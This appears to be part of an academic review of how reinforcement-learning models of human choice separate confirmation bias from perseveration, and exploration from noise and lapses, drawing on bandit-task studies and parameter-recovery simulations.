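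Some differences in learning rates remained when the hybrid model was fitted to two older datasets. Palminteri and colleagues had interpreted their data from 40 people as confirmation bias. Under the hybrid model, the bias vanished for the half who saw one outcome and became weak for the half who saw both (p = 0.03). In Niv and colleagues' data from 16 people, participants still learned more from bad outcomes than from good ones, and the estimate of φ was close to zero. Sugawara and Katahira suggest that the forced choices in Niv's task, where participants sometimes had only one option to pick, may have weakened the influence of past choices.

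Palminteri replied with a larger reanalysis, *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023), which covered nine experiments with 363 people and 126,192 choices. Adding a gradual choice trace significantly reduced the estimated bias. But the bias remained when Palminteri combined the experiments, and it differed significantly from zero in most of the individual experiments. Palminteri concluded that confirmation bias is a robust feature of human learning.

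### False bias in a model that contains both processes

That conclusion holds only if the hybrid model estimates the bias correctly. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran argue in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?* that it does not. Their manuscript is undated and names no journal, and its newest citation is from March 2024. It covers the same four studies as Palminteri's reanalysis and counts them as ten experiments.

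They first fitted each participant's choices with a model that has a choice trace and a single learning rate. Using those estimates, they simulated 1,001 new records per participant, with the same task and number of rounds as the original. They then fitted the hybrid model to the simulated records. Every simulated player learned equally from good and bad outcomes, so any difference between the fitted learning rates had to be false.

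Fitting the hybrid model with the method of the earlier studies gave an absolute bias, α₊ − α₋, significantly above zero in nine of the ten experiments. The normalised bias, (α₊ − α₋)/(α₊ + α₋), was significantly above zero in all ten. The estimates of φ were also too low, so the fitted learning rates accounted for some of the repetition.

The error occurred in only one direction. When the simulated players had a real confirmation bias and no perseveration, fitting the hybrid model did not produce a false tendency to repeat. A finding of no bias with this model, such as Sugawara and Katahira's, is therefore harder to dismiss than a finding of bias.

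#### The effect of priors

Part of the false bias comes from the prior. Vidal-Perez and colleagues used a bell-shaped prior for φ, centred on 0 with a variance of 1. People in these experiments mostly perseverate, so the prior pulls their φ down towards zero. The fit can then account for some of their repetition with a higher α₊ and a lower α₋ instead.

To measure this, the researchers simulated players from the hybrid model and tried to recover their parameters. With priors, the estimates of φ were too low by 0.29 on average, and the estimates of α₊ − α₋ were too high by 0.031. Without priors, the estimates of φ were too low by 0.13, and those of α₊ − α₋ were too low by 0.013. Players who learned symmetrically still appeared to have a confirmation bias without priors, although a smaller one.

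Vidal-Perez and colleagues say they used the priors of earlier work, but Sugawara and Katahira's prior for φ was wider, with a variance of 5. The difference matters at realistic values of φ, which averaged 2.43 under symmetric learning in one of Palminteri's experiments. With a variance of 1, the fit selects φ = 2.43 over φ = 0 only if it makes the choices at least 19 times as probable. With a variance of 5, a factor of 1.8 is enough. Sugawara and Katahira's own analysis therefore probably suffered less from this bias than the new figures suggest.

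Their online data support the same conclusion. In the session that showed both outcomes, Sugawara and Katahira found no significant bias with the wider prior, whereas Vidal-Perez and colleagues found one in the same choices with the narrower prior. The two analyses also differ in the number of learning rates, so the prior may not fully explain the discrepancy.

#### How many rounds would be enough?

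Maximum likelihood estimates become accurate as a record grows, but the theory does not specify the length needed. Vidal-Perez and colleagues simulated symmetric learners with φ = 2.43 on one of Palminteri's tasks, for between 96 and 9,600 rounds. The false bias shrank quickly at first but remained statistically significant until about 7,000 rounds. With priors, it remained significant until around 100,000. The researchers say these experiments usually last 200 to 400 rounds, and the ten they analysed range from 96 to 720.

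The 7,000-round cut-off is the length at which the false bias becomes too small to detect with 4,000 simulated records at each length. A larger simulation can detect a smaller bias. If the bias is inversely proportional to the number of rounds, as small-sample bias usually is, 400 records at each length would have put the cut-off near 700 rounds. The cut-off therefore doesn't establish how many rounds a study needs, because that depends on how much false bias the study can tolerate.

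The size of the false bias in a study of ordinary length is more useful. In another simulation, of 2,000 symmetric learners doing 192 rounds each, the average false α₊ − α₋ was 0.04 without priors. The overall estimate from the ten real experiments is around 0.1, so a false bias of 0.04 would be a large part of it, but not all.

The players in that simulation had φ values spread evenly between −10 and 8, with an average of −1, so as a group they tended to switch rather than repeat. They still appeared to have a confirmation bias. People with a strongly positive φ produce a large false bias, and people with a negative φ produce a small one in the opposite direction, so the two do not cancel out. A researcher therefore can't dismiss the problem by showing that participants did not perseverate on average.

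### Testing the bias against what perseveration would produce

Because fitting the hybrid model yields some bias even where there is none, Vidal-Perez and colleagues compare the bias in real data with the bias expected from perseveration alone. They fit the symmetric model to every participant by maximum likelihood, simulate 1,001 records for each, and fit the hybrid model to every record. For an experiment with 20 people, this gives 20,020 false biases. They draw 20 of these at random, take the mean, and repeat this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these means at least as large as the real participants' mean bias.

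As a check, they ran the procedure on simulated symmetric learners, and it correctly found no bias. It failed this check when they used priors, because the prior makes the first estimates of φ too low. The simulated players then repeat choices less than the real ones and show too little false bias for a fair comparison.

The results for the ten experiments are mixed. Lefebvre and colleagues ran two of them, Palminteri and colleagues two, Chambon and colleagues four, and Sugawara and Katahira two, with the same participants in both:

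| Experiment | People | Rounds each | Outcomes shown | Bias on absolute measure | Bias on normalised measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lefebvre 1 | 50 | 96 | Chosen option | Yes | Yes |
| Lefebvre 2 | 35 | 96 | Chosen option | Yes | No |
| Palminteri 1 | 20 | 192 | Chosen option | No | No |
| Palminteri 2 | 20 | 192 | Both options | Yes | Yes |
| Chambon 1 | 24 | 720 | Chosen option | No | Yes |
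| Chambon 2 | 24 | 640 | Both options | Yes | No |
| Chambon 3 | 30 | 360 | Chosen option | No | No |
| Chambon 4 | 20 | 600 | Chosen option | Yes | Yes |
| Sugawara and Katahira 1 | 143 | 192 | Chosen option | No | No |
| Sugawara and Katahira 2 | 143 | 192 | Both options | No | No |

Five experiments show a significant bias on the absolute measure and four on the normalised one, but only three on both. With the hybrid model with priors, the counts were six on the absolute measure and eight on the normalised one. The two measures can disagree because the normalised one divides the difference between the learning rates by their sum, so the same difference gives a larger bias when a person learns slowly. For example, learning rates of 0.60 and 0.50 give a normalised bias of 0.09, while rates of 0.15 and 0.05 give 0.5.

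This is still far more than chance would produce, since only about one test in twenty should be significant if nobody had a bias. Averaged over all ten experiments, the bias was significantly larger than perseveration would produce (p < 0.001 on both measures). The evidence favours a real effect of some kind in at least some of these experiments.

The largest sample is the main reason for doubt. Sugawara and Katahira's 143 participants failed on both measures whether they saw one outcome or two, and small sample size explains that less easily than it would in a group of 20. The task may explain part of the failure, because their participants had 1.5 seconds to respond and saw feedback for a fixed time, whereas Palminteri's earlier participants responded and viewed feedback at their own pace.

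Passing the test rules out only one alternative, symmetric learning with a choice trace. Vidal-Perez and colleagues list several other processes that make people stay with an option. A person who sees only one outcome may assume that the other option would have done the opposite, which widens the gap between their values. She may learn more slowly once the task seems stable, so it takes many losses to change her mind. Random errors in updating can raise the value of an option and lead her to choose it again. Choosing an option may even make her like it more. Any of these could leave extra repetition that appears as confirmation bias in the hybrid model.

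### Looking for the bias without fitting a model

Some researchers have looked instead for choice patterns that only a learning bias could produce. Palminteri and Lebreton proposed three in 2022, and Vidal-Perez and colleagues simulated each with biased learners and with symmetric learners that perseverate.

In the first, a person chooses between two options that both pay off half the time, and a biased learner comes to prefer one of them. In the second, the better option becomes the worse one halfway through, and a biased learner is slow to switch. Perseveration produced both patterns in the simulations, so neither pattern is enough to show a learning bias.

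The third pattern does separate them. The person chooses between a safe option that always gives 0 points and a risky one that wins or loses a point with equal probability. A strongly biased learner prefers the risky option because wins count for more than losses, whereas perseveration pushes people towards the safe one. But the simulated learners preferred the risky option only when their bias was larger than the 0.1 or so that real data suggest. With a smaller bias, they preferred the safe option. Perseveration may therefore hide the bias in someone who has both, and enjoying risk may be mistaken for the bias.

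The results of Katahira's regression also depended on the task. Vidal-Perez and colleagues simulated the task that Katahira had used, with 200 rounds in which the better option changed three times. Symmetric learners with a positive φ gave no false signature, as Katahira had found, but those with a negative φ did. In a task of 50 rounds in which one option paid 75% of the time and the other 25% throughout, symmetric learners gave the false signature at every level of perseveration tested, positive or negative. This is probably because the regression leaves out everything before the last two rounds. In the worked example there were no earlier rounds, but in a real session they affect both the person's values and whether she chooses the same option twice.

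#### A new task

Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose a task in which perseveration should have no effect on the critical choices. It has four options, which differ in their average payoff and in how much the payoff varies:

| Option | Average payoff | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| High and variable | 2 | 1 |
| High and steady | 2 | 0.5 |
| Low and variable | 1 | 1 |
| Low and steady | 1 | 0.5 |

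In the learning phase, the participant makes 50 choices between the high-and-variable and low-and-steady options, and 50 between the high-and-steady and low-and-variable options. She sees the outcomes of both options each time, and will mostly choose the high one. If she has a confirmation bias, she learns most from good outcomes of the options she chooses and bad outcomes of the options she rejects. She therefore overrates the high-and-variable option, which has the best outcomes, and underrates the low-and-variable option, which has the worst.

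In the second phase, she chooses between the two high options and between the two low ones, without seeing outcomes. A biased learner should prefer the variable option in the high pair and the steady option in the low pair. Someone who likes risk should prefer the variable option in both pairs. A symmetric learner who perseverates should have no preference on average, because she has chosen the two options in each pair about equally often.

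The logic is sound, but the researchers have only simulated the task so far, and the effect may be hard to detect in people. If the learning rates are 0.45 and 0.35, a difference close to the average in real data, a rough calculation with the β from their simulations gives a preference of only about 52%. An option's last few outcomes affect its final value much more than the bias does, so two equally biased people could easily end up with opposite preferences. A study would probably need a few hundred participants.

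### What the dispute has settled

Both sides now agree that models without a gradual choice trace exaggerate confirmation bias, so early estimates from them were too high. A trace that covers only the last choice does not correct this. In simulations by Vidal-Perez and colleagues, even a model with the right terms could still give estimates that were wrong on average in a session of normal length. A perseveration term reduces the confusion between repetition and learning, but researchers have to measure how much remains before interpreting the result. It is still unclear whether people in general have a confirmation bias in these tasks, because the pooled data suggest that they do and the largest single sample suggests that they do not.

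Leaving out perseveration distorts β and both learning rates, as well as the difference between the rates. Researchers in Japan gave 453 people an online task in which each round assigned a 15-point win to one of two pictures and a 15-point loss to one of them. The model had one learning rate for wins and another for losses. Without a choice trace, the estimates of both learning rates were lower and the estimate of β was higher. In simulations with φ = 2, about the median for these participants, leaving out the trace roughly halved the estimated learning rates, and for larger φ it more than doubled the estimated β. When learning is slow, values change little from round to round, which resembles repetition, and a higher β makes up for the smaller value differences.

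Whether a model includes a choice trace can determine whether an effect appears. Earlier work with the same kind of task had reported that people learn faster from outcomes whose pattern keeps changing. In the Japanese data, this effect was clear when the model had no choice trace but almost disappeared when the researchers added one. People still learned faster from wins than from losses after this change, and the researchers' prior for φ was too wide to explain the difference. However, this result differs from confirmation bias because the model's learning rate for wins also applies when an expected win fails to appear.

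The participants did the task again about six weeks later, which shows how consistently these parameters describe a person. β and φ were fairly stable, but the learning rates and τ were not. None was as stable as questionnaires about mental health, most of which had test-retest correlations above 0.8 over the same period. Estimation error accounts for part of this instability. In a recovery study with 100 rounds, the correlation between true and estimated values was 0.93 for φ, 0.76 for β and 0.70 for the learning rates. The perseveration term was thus easier to estimate than the learning rates, which usually interest researchers more.

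The evidence for differences between individuals or patient groups is therefore weaker than the evidence for an average bias. Vidal-Perez and colleagues give the example of a report that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder learn less from negative outcomes. If these patients perseverate more, part of that perseveration would appear in the hybrid model as a learning bias, even if their learning is normal. The size of the false bias also depends on how random a person's choices are, so two groups with the same φ could still appear to learn differently. The new test does not solve this problem, because it compares a group's average with what perseveration would produce and gives no corrected estimate for any one person.

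## How can exploration be told apart from error?

Suppose a woman has learned that option A gives 4 points more than option B, but she still picks B on 25 of the next 100 rounds. She may want to find out whether B has improved, which is directed exploration. She may be varying her choices without aiming at any option, which is random exploration and also tells her something about B. She may have made an error when she last updated her value for B, so that she now overvalues it. Or her attention may have lapsed. If the value difference in the model stays at 4 points, the softmax rule gives β = 0.27 in all four cases, because the estimate depends only on that difference and on how often she picks B.

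This ambiguity makes differences between people harder to interpret. *Expecting the unexpected*, a review of how learning under uncertainty develops with age, found that β was among the parameters that differed most consistently between age groups. But a teenager with a low β could be exploring out of curiosity or making careless errors.

The four causes do lead to different patterns of choice:

| Cause | When it is more common | Which option she picks |
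|---|---|---|
| Directed exploration | When many choices remain | The more uncertain one |
| Random exploration | When many choices remain | Any, but mostly ones close in value to the best |
| Error in a stored value | After surprising outcomes | The overrated one, often several times |
| Lapse | Regardless of values, sometimes in runs | Any, equally often |

### Changing what information is worth

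Information about B is useful only if the woman will choose again. Wilson and colleagues built the Horizon task on this idea in 2014. A participant plays many short games, each with two new slot machines. Each machine has its own average payout, and individual payouts vary around it with a standard deviation of 8 points, according to *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*. The computer dictates the first four choices of every game, and the participant then makes either one free choice or six.

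In an ordinary bandit task, people more often play the options they like, so the option they know best is usually the one they value most, and avoiding an unknown option looks like avoiding a poor one. The Horizon task uses forced choices to control what the participant knows about each machine. In the "unequal" games, she sees one machine once and the other three times, regardless of which is better, which removes part of this problem. In the "equal" games, she sees each machine twice, so neither is more informative than the other.

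*A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* defines directed exploration as the increase, from short games to long ones, in how often she picks the less familiar machine in unequal games. It defines random exploration as the increase, again from short games to long ones, in how often she picks the machine with the lower average in equal games. Wilson and colleagues found that people with more choices ahead sought more information and chose more variably.

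Both measures are differences between long and short games because people also pick or avoid unfamiliar options for reasons unrelated to learning. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that the games with a single free choice serve as a baseline for such attitudes and for general variability. They can also serve as a baseline for perseveration. Suppose the two machines in an unequal game have paid equally well, and perseveration adds 1.0 to a player's log-odds of choosing the machine she has played three times. If information is worth nothing to her with one choice left, she picks the less familiar machine 27% of the time. If information is worth 0.8 in log-odds to her with six choices left, she picks that machine 45% of the time. She still prefers the familiar machine, but the difference in log-odds between the two games is 0.8, the value of information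 to her in the longer game.

Comparing the two kinds of game also removes most of the effect of lapses. If she lapses on 10% of choices in both, the measured differences shrink by a tenth, but the lapses alone can't create a difference.

The measure of random exploration is harder to interpret. A person may think more carefully about a choice when it is her only one than when it is the first of six, and then her choices would be more variable in long games even if she had no wish to explore. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism for reduced random exploration in older adults* similarly suggests that older people may choose less variably than younger people because they are more cautious and require more evidence before they respond, whether or not they are less curious.

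Some of the variability may not be random. A participant might, for example, give extra weight to the last payout she saw, and a model without that rule would treat the resulting choices as noise. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* addresses this distinction. In principle, a researcher can test for it by showing the same game twice, far enough apart that the participant doesn't recognise it. If she picks the lower machine 20% of the time purely by chance, her two choices will match in 68% of games, whereas they will match in every game if a fixed rule produces all of those picks.

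Other evidence also suggests that the two kinds of exploration are distinct. Magnetic stimulation of the right frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, changed directed exploration but not random exploration. How steeply people discount future rewards is related only to directed exploration, which makes sense because the benefit of information comes later. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality and psychiatric assessments* compares the Horizon task with two other bandit tasks. It reports that exploration can be measured across tasks, which is more encouraging than the earlier findings on learning rates, but that it does not predict how people answer personality and psychiatric questionnaires.

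### Relative and total uncertainty

Gershman proposed a way to separate the two kinds of exploration within a single task, without changing the number of choices. It uses the chooser's uncertainty U about each option, expressed as a standard deviation, and predicts each choice from three quantities:

P(A) = Φ[w₁(Q_A − Q_B) + w₂(U_A − U_B) + w₃(Q_A − Q_B)/√(U_A² + U_B²)]

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability, much as the softmax rule does. The first term is the value difference. The second is relative uncertainty, and a positive w₂ means the person favours the option she knows less about. The third is the value difference divided by total uncertainty.

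The third term comes from Thompson sampling, a strategy in which a person imagines one plausible payout for each option and picks the option with the higher one. If A is worth 4 points more than B and the uncertainties are 3 and 4, total uncertainty is 5, and she picks A with probability Φ(4/5), or 79%. If both uncertainties double, the probability falls to 66%. Her choices therefore become less random as she learns more about the options.

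Relative uncertainty therefore shifts the choice curve towards one option, while total uncertainty flattens it. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* reports that Gershman found both effects in a task with two options. A constant β cannot produce either effect. But researchers have to calculate U from a model of an ideal learner, so they assign the same U to a participant who tracks her uncertainty badly, or not at all, as to one who tracks it well.

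### Curiosity hidden by repetition

An option becomes less uncertain each time a person chooses it, so the option she has just chosen is usually the one she knows most about. Curiosity therefore makes her more likely to switch, while perseveration makes her more likely to repeat her choice. Suppose A and B are equally valuable, she has just chosen A, and B is more uncertain. If curiosity adds 0.8 to the log-odds of choosing B and perseveration subtracts 1.0, the log-odds are −0.2, and she picks B 45% of the time. Fitting a model with an uncertainty bonus but no perseveration term will then make her appear slightly averse to uncertainty, even though she is curious.

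Adding a perseveration term doesn't help if every round is like this one, because strengths of 1.8 and 2.0 would predict the same choices as strengths of 0.8 and 1.0. The record must also include rounds in which the option just chosen is the more uncertain one. If payouts are stable and she has played A twenty times and then B once, perseveration and the pull toward uncertainty both favour B, and she picks it again 86% of the time. Together, the 45% and the 86% determine both strengths.

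This problem probably affected research on the restless bandit, a task introduced by Daw and colleagues in 2006 in which the average payouts of four options drift independently from round to round. They modelled learning with a Kalman filter, which tracks each option's value and uncertainty and learns faster about uncertain options. A plain softmax rule fitted the choices of 14 people better than one with an uncertainty bonus, so they found no evidence of directed exploration.

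In *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* (2020), Chakroun, Mathar and colleagues had 31 men play 300 rounds of the task in each of three sessions. The best of their eight models had both an uncertainty bonus and a bonus for repeating the last choice. They report that this model also does best on the 2006 data. Adding a term for total uncertainty made predictions slightly worse, so Gershman's second effect may depend on the task.

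None of the eight models they compared had a perseveration bonus without an uncertainty bonus. The better fit therefore shows that perseveration matters once the model includes curiosity, but not that curiosity matters once the model includes perseveration. The evidence for curiosity comes from the size of the estimated uncertainty bonus. Danwitz, Mathar and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter and Model Recovery of Reinforcement Learning Models for Restless Bandit Problems*, based their simulations on the estimates from the placebo sessions, where the average uncertainty bonus was 0.98 in the model with perseveration, with a standard deviation of 0.70 between people, and 0.15 in the model without it.

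With these settings, the uncertainty bonus for an option ignored for ten rounds nearly cancels the perseveration bonus. In the Kalman filter, the uncertainty of an option that a person plays every round settles at 3.9 points. It rises to 8.9 after ten rounds without a choice and approaches 15.5 if she never returns. With a bonus of 0.98 per point of uncertainty, an option she has ignored for ten rounds gains about 4.9 points on the one she keeps playing. The average perseveration bonus is 5.84 points. At the average β of 0.23, these bonuses equal 1.1 and 1.3 in log-odds, which leaves the typical participant with a net pull of about 0.2 towards repeating her choice.

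The restless bandit also lacks the rounds that would most easily separate a curiosity bonus from a perseveration bonus, those in which the option just chosen is not the least uncertain. In this model, the option just chosen is always the least uncertain, because a single observation lowers even the most uncertain option to 4.7 points of uncertainty by the next round, while an option she last played one round earlier stands at 4.8 or more. The model can still separate the two bonuses because the uncertainty gap grows the longer she stays with one option, while the perseveration bonus stays the same. When she switches, the curiosity bonus is largest for the option she has ignored longest, while the perseveration bonus is the same for all three options she could switch to.

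#### How well the two terms can be recovered

Danwitz and colleagues simulated 125 players, each with an uncertainty bonus and a perseveration bonus, for 300 rounds. True and estimated values correlated at 0.91 for β, 0.95 for the uncertainty bonus and 0.93 for perseveration. With 100 rounds, the correlations fell to 0.87, 0.82 and 0.87. Errors in one parameter were not noticeably correlated with errors in another.

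Danwitz and colleagues also tested whether model comparison picks out the model that generated the data. It identified the correct model for 79.69% of the players simulated with both bonuses, but for only 46.88% of those simulated with the uncertainty bonus alone. They argue that even if Daw and colleagues' participants had followed the uncertainty-bonus-only model, the 2006 comparison would have had a limited chance of finding it. The 46.88% rate is low partly because the simulated bonus averaged 0.15, so many players had almost no bonus and behaved as the plain softmax rule predicts.

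These figures are a best case, as Wilson and Collins warn is true of all recovery studies. Danwitz and colleagues simplified the fitting by setting drift and noise to their true values, because fits that tried to estimate them did not converge. They also used a perseveration bonus that covers only the last choice, whereas *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners in Restless Bandit Problems* found that the best model of human players needed an extra parameter for how far back the influence of past choices extends.

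A longer choice trace is hard to tell apart from an uncertainty bonus. In the Kalman filter, uncertainty depends on when a person last chose each option, not on the rewards it gave. The choice trace is also calculated only from past choices, and it falls as uncertainty rises. A person who likes to cycle through the options, without learning anything from them, would therefore seem to have an uncertainty bonus. Someone who tends to leave an option after a bad surprise might seem to have one too. The Horizon task can rule out such habits as the explanation if they are equally strong in short and long games.

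An uncertainty bonus may also combine two opposed motives. *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More* (Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts, 2012) proposes that people want both to learn about the unknown and to avoid it because it might be dangerous. If so, an estimated bonus near zero could come from someone who is indifferent to uncertainty or from someone who feels both motives strongly.

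Some findings still suggest that the uncertainty bonus measures something real. Chakroun and colleagues gave participants L-dopa, a drug that the body turns into dopamine, in one of three sessions. The drug lowered the uncertainty bonus but had no detectable effect on β or perseveration. They had predicted an increase, so the result needs replication. *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson's increases directed but not random exploration* reports the opposite effect in people with too little dopamine, which fits the drug result. In Danwitz and colleagues' simulations, players earned the most with a bonus of about 1.1, close to the human average of 0.98. For the typical participant, then, trying an uncertain option should not count as a mistake.

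### Errors in the stored value

The models so far assume that people update values exactly and that all randomness enters when they choose. A model with learning noise adds a random error to each update:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q) + error

In the usual version, larger prediction errors lead to larger random errors. Suppose A is worth 5 points to the woman, and exact updating would put B at 3, but a random error puts it at 7. With β = 0.3, she picks B 65% of the time instead of 35%. To an analyst who calculates the values without noise, she seems to be choosing the worse option, even though she values B more than A.

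Noise in choosing is new every round, but an error that learning noise leaves in a stored value lasts until she corrects it. If she doesn't pick B, her value for it stays too high, at 7. If she picks it and it pays 3 points, her value falls to 5 with α = 0.5, and to 4 after another 3-point payout. Learning noise therefore produces runs of the same apparently wrong choice. Perseveration also produces runs, so a model that includes only one of the two processes is likely to overestimate that process's effect.

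French researchers fitted a model with noise in both learning and choosing to people's choices in bandit tasks. They attributed most non-greedy choices, in which a person passes over the option with the highest calculated value, to noise in learning, and a minority to noise in choosing, which includes random exploration. Brain and pupil measurements support this conclusion. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex after a reward and brief widening of the pupils both predicted how much the next update would vary.

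If they are right, a low β in the standard model is little evidence of exploration. Q in a fitted model would also be the value a perfect learner would hold given the same outcomes, which may differ from the value the person acts on. A model with learning noise can estimate how large the errors usually are, but a single choice gives little information about the error behind it.

Learning noise could also explain part of Gershman's total-uncertainty effect. When payouts are stable, total uncertainty and prediction errors are both highest at the start of a game. If updating errors grow with prediction errors, early choices will vary more even in someone who isn't exploring.

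People seem to adjust the two kinds of noise separately. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* estimated both in three conditions. In the one with more volatile payouts, participants chose more variably but made smaller errors in learning. These changes have opposite effects on how consistent choices look, so a model with only β could easily miss both.

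### Lapses and periods of inattention

The estimated lapse rate can depend heavily on how researchers fit the model. In *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, 47 people did a four-armed bandit task twice, and the best model included a lapse rate. The estimate rose in the second session by 1.29 standard deviations of the individual changes, which could mean that people grew bored, but there was no significant change when the researchers fitted both sessions under a single prior.

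Ignoring lapses is risky too, because in simulations, outlying choices on as few as 5% of rounds could weaken a study's power to detect a difference between conditions. One remedy is to penalise a single surprising choice less heavily when fitting the model, which made estimates much more accurate in the same simulations, especially for β. However, a deliberate test of an option that has given poor rewards is also surprising, so this method may discard exploration along with the lapses.

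A hidden Markov model allows for the periods of inattention that a fixed lapse rate misses. It assumes that on each round the person is either attentive and follows the choice rule, or inattentive and picks at random. The researcher can't observe which state she is in, but can use the model to estimate from her choices how likely she is to switch states and how likely she was to be inattentive on each round.

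Suppose a person has a 2% chance of becoming inattentive each round and a 10% chance of recovering, so over a long session she is inattentive one sixth of the time. On easy choices, she picks the worse option 5% of the time when attentive and 50% when not. After one such error, the probability that she is inattentive rises from 17% to 67%. After a second error in a row it is 94%, and after a third 98%. A good choice after that lowers it only to 80%. If lapses instead occurred independently at a fixed rate of one sixth, the probability that she was inattentive would be 67% for each error, however close together the errors were.

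The model then gives choices from inattentive periods little weight in the estimate of β. This should improve the estimate if those periods really do reflect inattention, but nothing in the model tests whether they do. *Touchscreen Response Precision Is Sensitive to the Explore/Exploit Trade-off* draws on a hidden Markov model of mice choosing between two sides of a screen, in which the more random state counts as exploration. A person who tries every option several times after the payouts change can produce the same run of low-valued choices as someone who isn't paying attention.

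Her later choices may help distinguish exploration from inattention. If she was exploring, the payouts she received during that period should influence her later choices, and she should explore more when many rounds remain. If she wasn't paying attention, she probably learned little from those payouts. But many two-state models update values the same way in both states, which amounts to assuming that she learned just as much while inattentive. To use this evidence, a researcher has to give the inattentive state its own learning rate and have enough rounds in that state to estimate it.

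## Do the fitted values match the person's own values?

Even when a model's parameters can be recovered from simulated choices, the model may still misdescribe a real person. To check its value estimates, researchers need a measure of value that wasn't used in the fitting. They can ask people how much they like each option, offer the options in new combinations, or change what an option is worth and see whether behaviour changes to match. Value means a learned expectation of reward in the experiments with points, and a preference people had before the experiment in those with snacks.

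### Ratings and changed rewards

In an ordinary bandit task, people choose the better options more often, so value and repetition rise together. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) used a task that separates them. Participants learned how many points each of eight shapes was worth, from 1 to 9. The points never changed, and participants saw the points for both shapes after every choice. Two of the shapes were worth 5 points. In each session, one of them appeared 30 times beside a 3-point shape and 10 times beside a 7-point shape, and the other had the opposite schedule. Someone who always chooses the shape worth more picks the first 5-point shape 30 times per session and the second only 10 times. Over five daily sessions, the gap grows to 100 choices, although both are worth 5 points. The task also had matching pairs at 3 and 7 points.

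After the last session, participants chose among the shapes in every combination without seeing points, then rated how much they liked each one. The analysis covered 213 people. A one-standard-deviation advantage in reward raised the log-odds of choosing a shape by 2.258, which turns an even choice into a 91% preference. The same advantage in past choice frequency raised the log-odds by 0.222, which gives a 56% preference. Ratings rose with reward (b = 0.593) but not with choice frequency (b = −0.029, p = 0.505). So people were slightly more likely to choose shapes they had often picked before, without detectably liking them more. This matches the separation of value and perseveration in models that give each its own term.

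However, the ratings can't rule out a small effect of repetition on liking. The 95% interval for the frequency coefficient has an upper limit of about 0.056. Frequency affected choices a tenth as much as reward did. If the same ratio held for ratings, the frequency coefficient would be 0.059, barely outside that interval.

The model comparisons are harder to interpret. In Nebe and colleagues' preregistered comparison, value learning alone beat a model that added a choice trace, and the evidence strongly favored the combination for only 18 people. In a later exploratory analysis, they forced the weights on value and the choice trace to add up to 10, and this restricted combination beat value learning by more than 10 points for 211 people. The unrestricted combination can fit the choices at least as well as the restricted one, and its extra parameter adds a penalty of only about 7 points in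 a record of this length, so it should also have beaten value learning for those 211. Yet it lost to value learning by more than 10 points for 140 people. Probably the models differed in some other way, such as the limits on their parameters, or the search missed the best estimates. The test choices and ratings are better evidence than either comparison.

Many of the same people also pressed a button to earn snacks. After eating one of the snacks until they were full, they rated it lower but kept pressing for it about as often as before, so an analyst who inferred value from the presses would have missed the change. Other laboratories have had mixed results with this method, and pressing a button takes so little effort that a person may not bother to stop. In another task, about half the participants learned over four days how to earn the most valuable diamonds, and one kind of diamond then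 became worthless. Their choices followed the new values, and only their slower responses showed a trace of the old habit.

### New pairings

If a person only ever chooses between A and B, or between C and D, her choices say nothing about how she values A relative to C. Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham (2017), in *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, used this gap to test what people learn. A person might learn how often each option pays, which is its absolute value, or how much better it is than its usual partner, which is its relative value. When she sees both outcomes on every round, the two kinds of learner make the same choices during training. They differ only when she meets a new pairing:

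| New choice | Chance of reward | Partner's chance in training | Absolute values favour | Relative values favour | Participants favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or C | 70% or 50% | 50% or 30% | A | Neither | Neither |
| E or G | 80% or 80% | 20% or 60% | Neither | E | E |
| J or K | 60% or 80% | 10% or 70% | K | J | J |

In the last case, people preferred the option that paid less often because it had looked good next to a poor alternative. Across the first two experiments, the absolute-value model assigned participants' first choices in the new pairings an average probability of 43% and 42%, below the 50% expected by chance. The relative-value model assigned them 62% and 63%. A researcher could have fitted absolute values to the training choices very well and still predicted the wrong preference.

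A choice trace also predicts all three results. People choose an option more often when its partner is poor, because it is easy to recognise as the better one. J would therefore build up a stronger trace than K, while A and C would build up similar ones. Klein and colleagues checked whether people who had chosen an option more often in training were more likely to prefer it afterwards, and found no significant effect. But the first two experiments had only 30 and 24 participants, and each person made only one first choice in a new pairing, so the check could easily miss a modest effect.

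The experiment by Nebe and colleagues has the opposite problem. Its often-chosen 5-point shape usually appeared beside a worse one, so relative value would favour it as well. But relative value can't explain most of the participants' choices, because those choices closely followed the actual points. People probably learn absolute values better from five days of fixed payouts than from 30 rounds of uncertain ones.

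A second task from the same study avoids the problem by removing rewards. On each round, a frame marked which of two figures participants had to select, and in one pair it marked the same figure 80% of the time. After 600 rounds with that pair, participants chose this figure slightly more often when free to choose (b = 0.144, p = 0.039), but again did not rate it higher. The effect was no larger in people more prone to giving socially desirable answers, which makes it less likely that participants were trying to please the researchers. The result is only just significant, so it needs replication. If it holds up, it would show that repetition can influence choice without reward.

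### Learning without stored values

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, questions whether gradual learning from reward involves values at all. The analysis covers seven datasets with 594 people. On each round, participants saw a picture and pressed one of three keys, only one of which was correct for that picture. They had to learn the correct keys for two to six pictures at a time. With two, they could hold the answers in working memory. With six, they had to rely more on a slower process that builds up over many rounds, which researchers usually assume is value learning.

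Collins tested that assumption by looking at repeated errors. Suppose the correct key for a triangle is 2, and a woman has pressed key 1 three times and key 3 once. If each failure lowers the value of the key she pressed, her next error should be more likely to be key 3 than key 1. With few pictures, people avoided the errors they had made most often, but with six pictures this avoidance disappeared in four of the five datasets that included that condition. Late in learning with many pictures, participants in two datasets tended to repeat the wrong key they had pressed more often.

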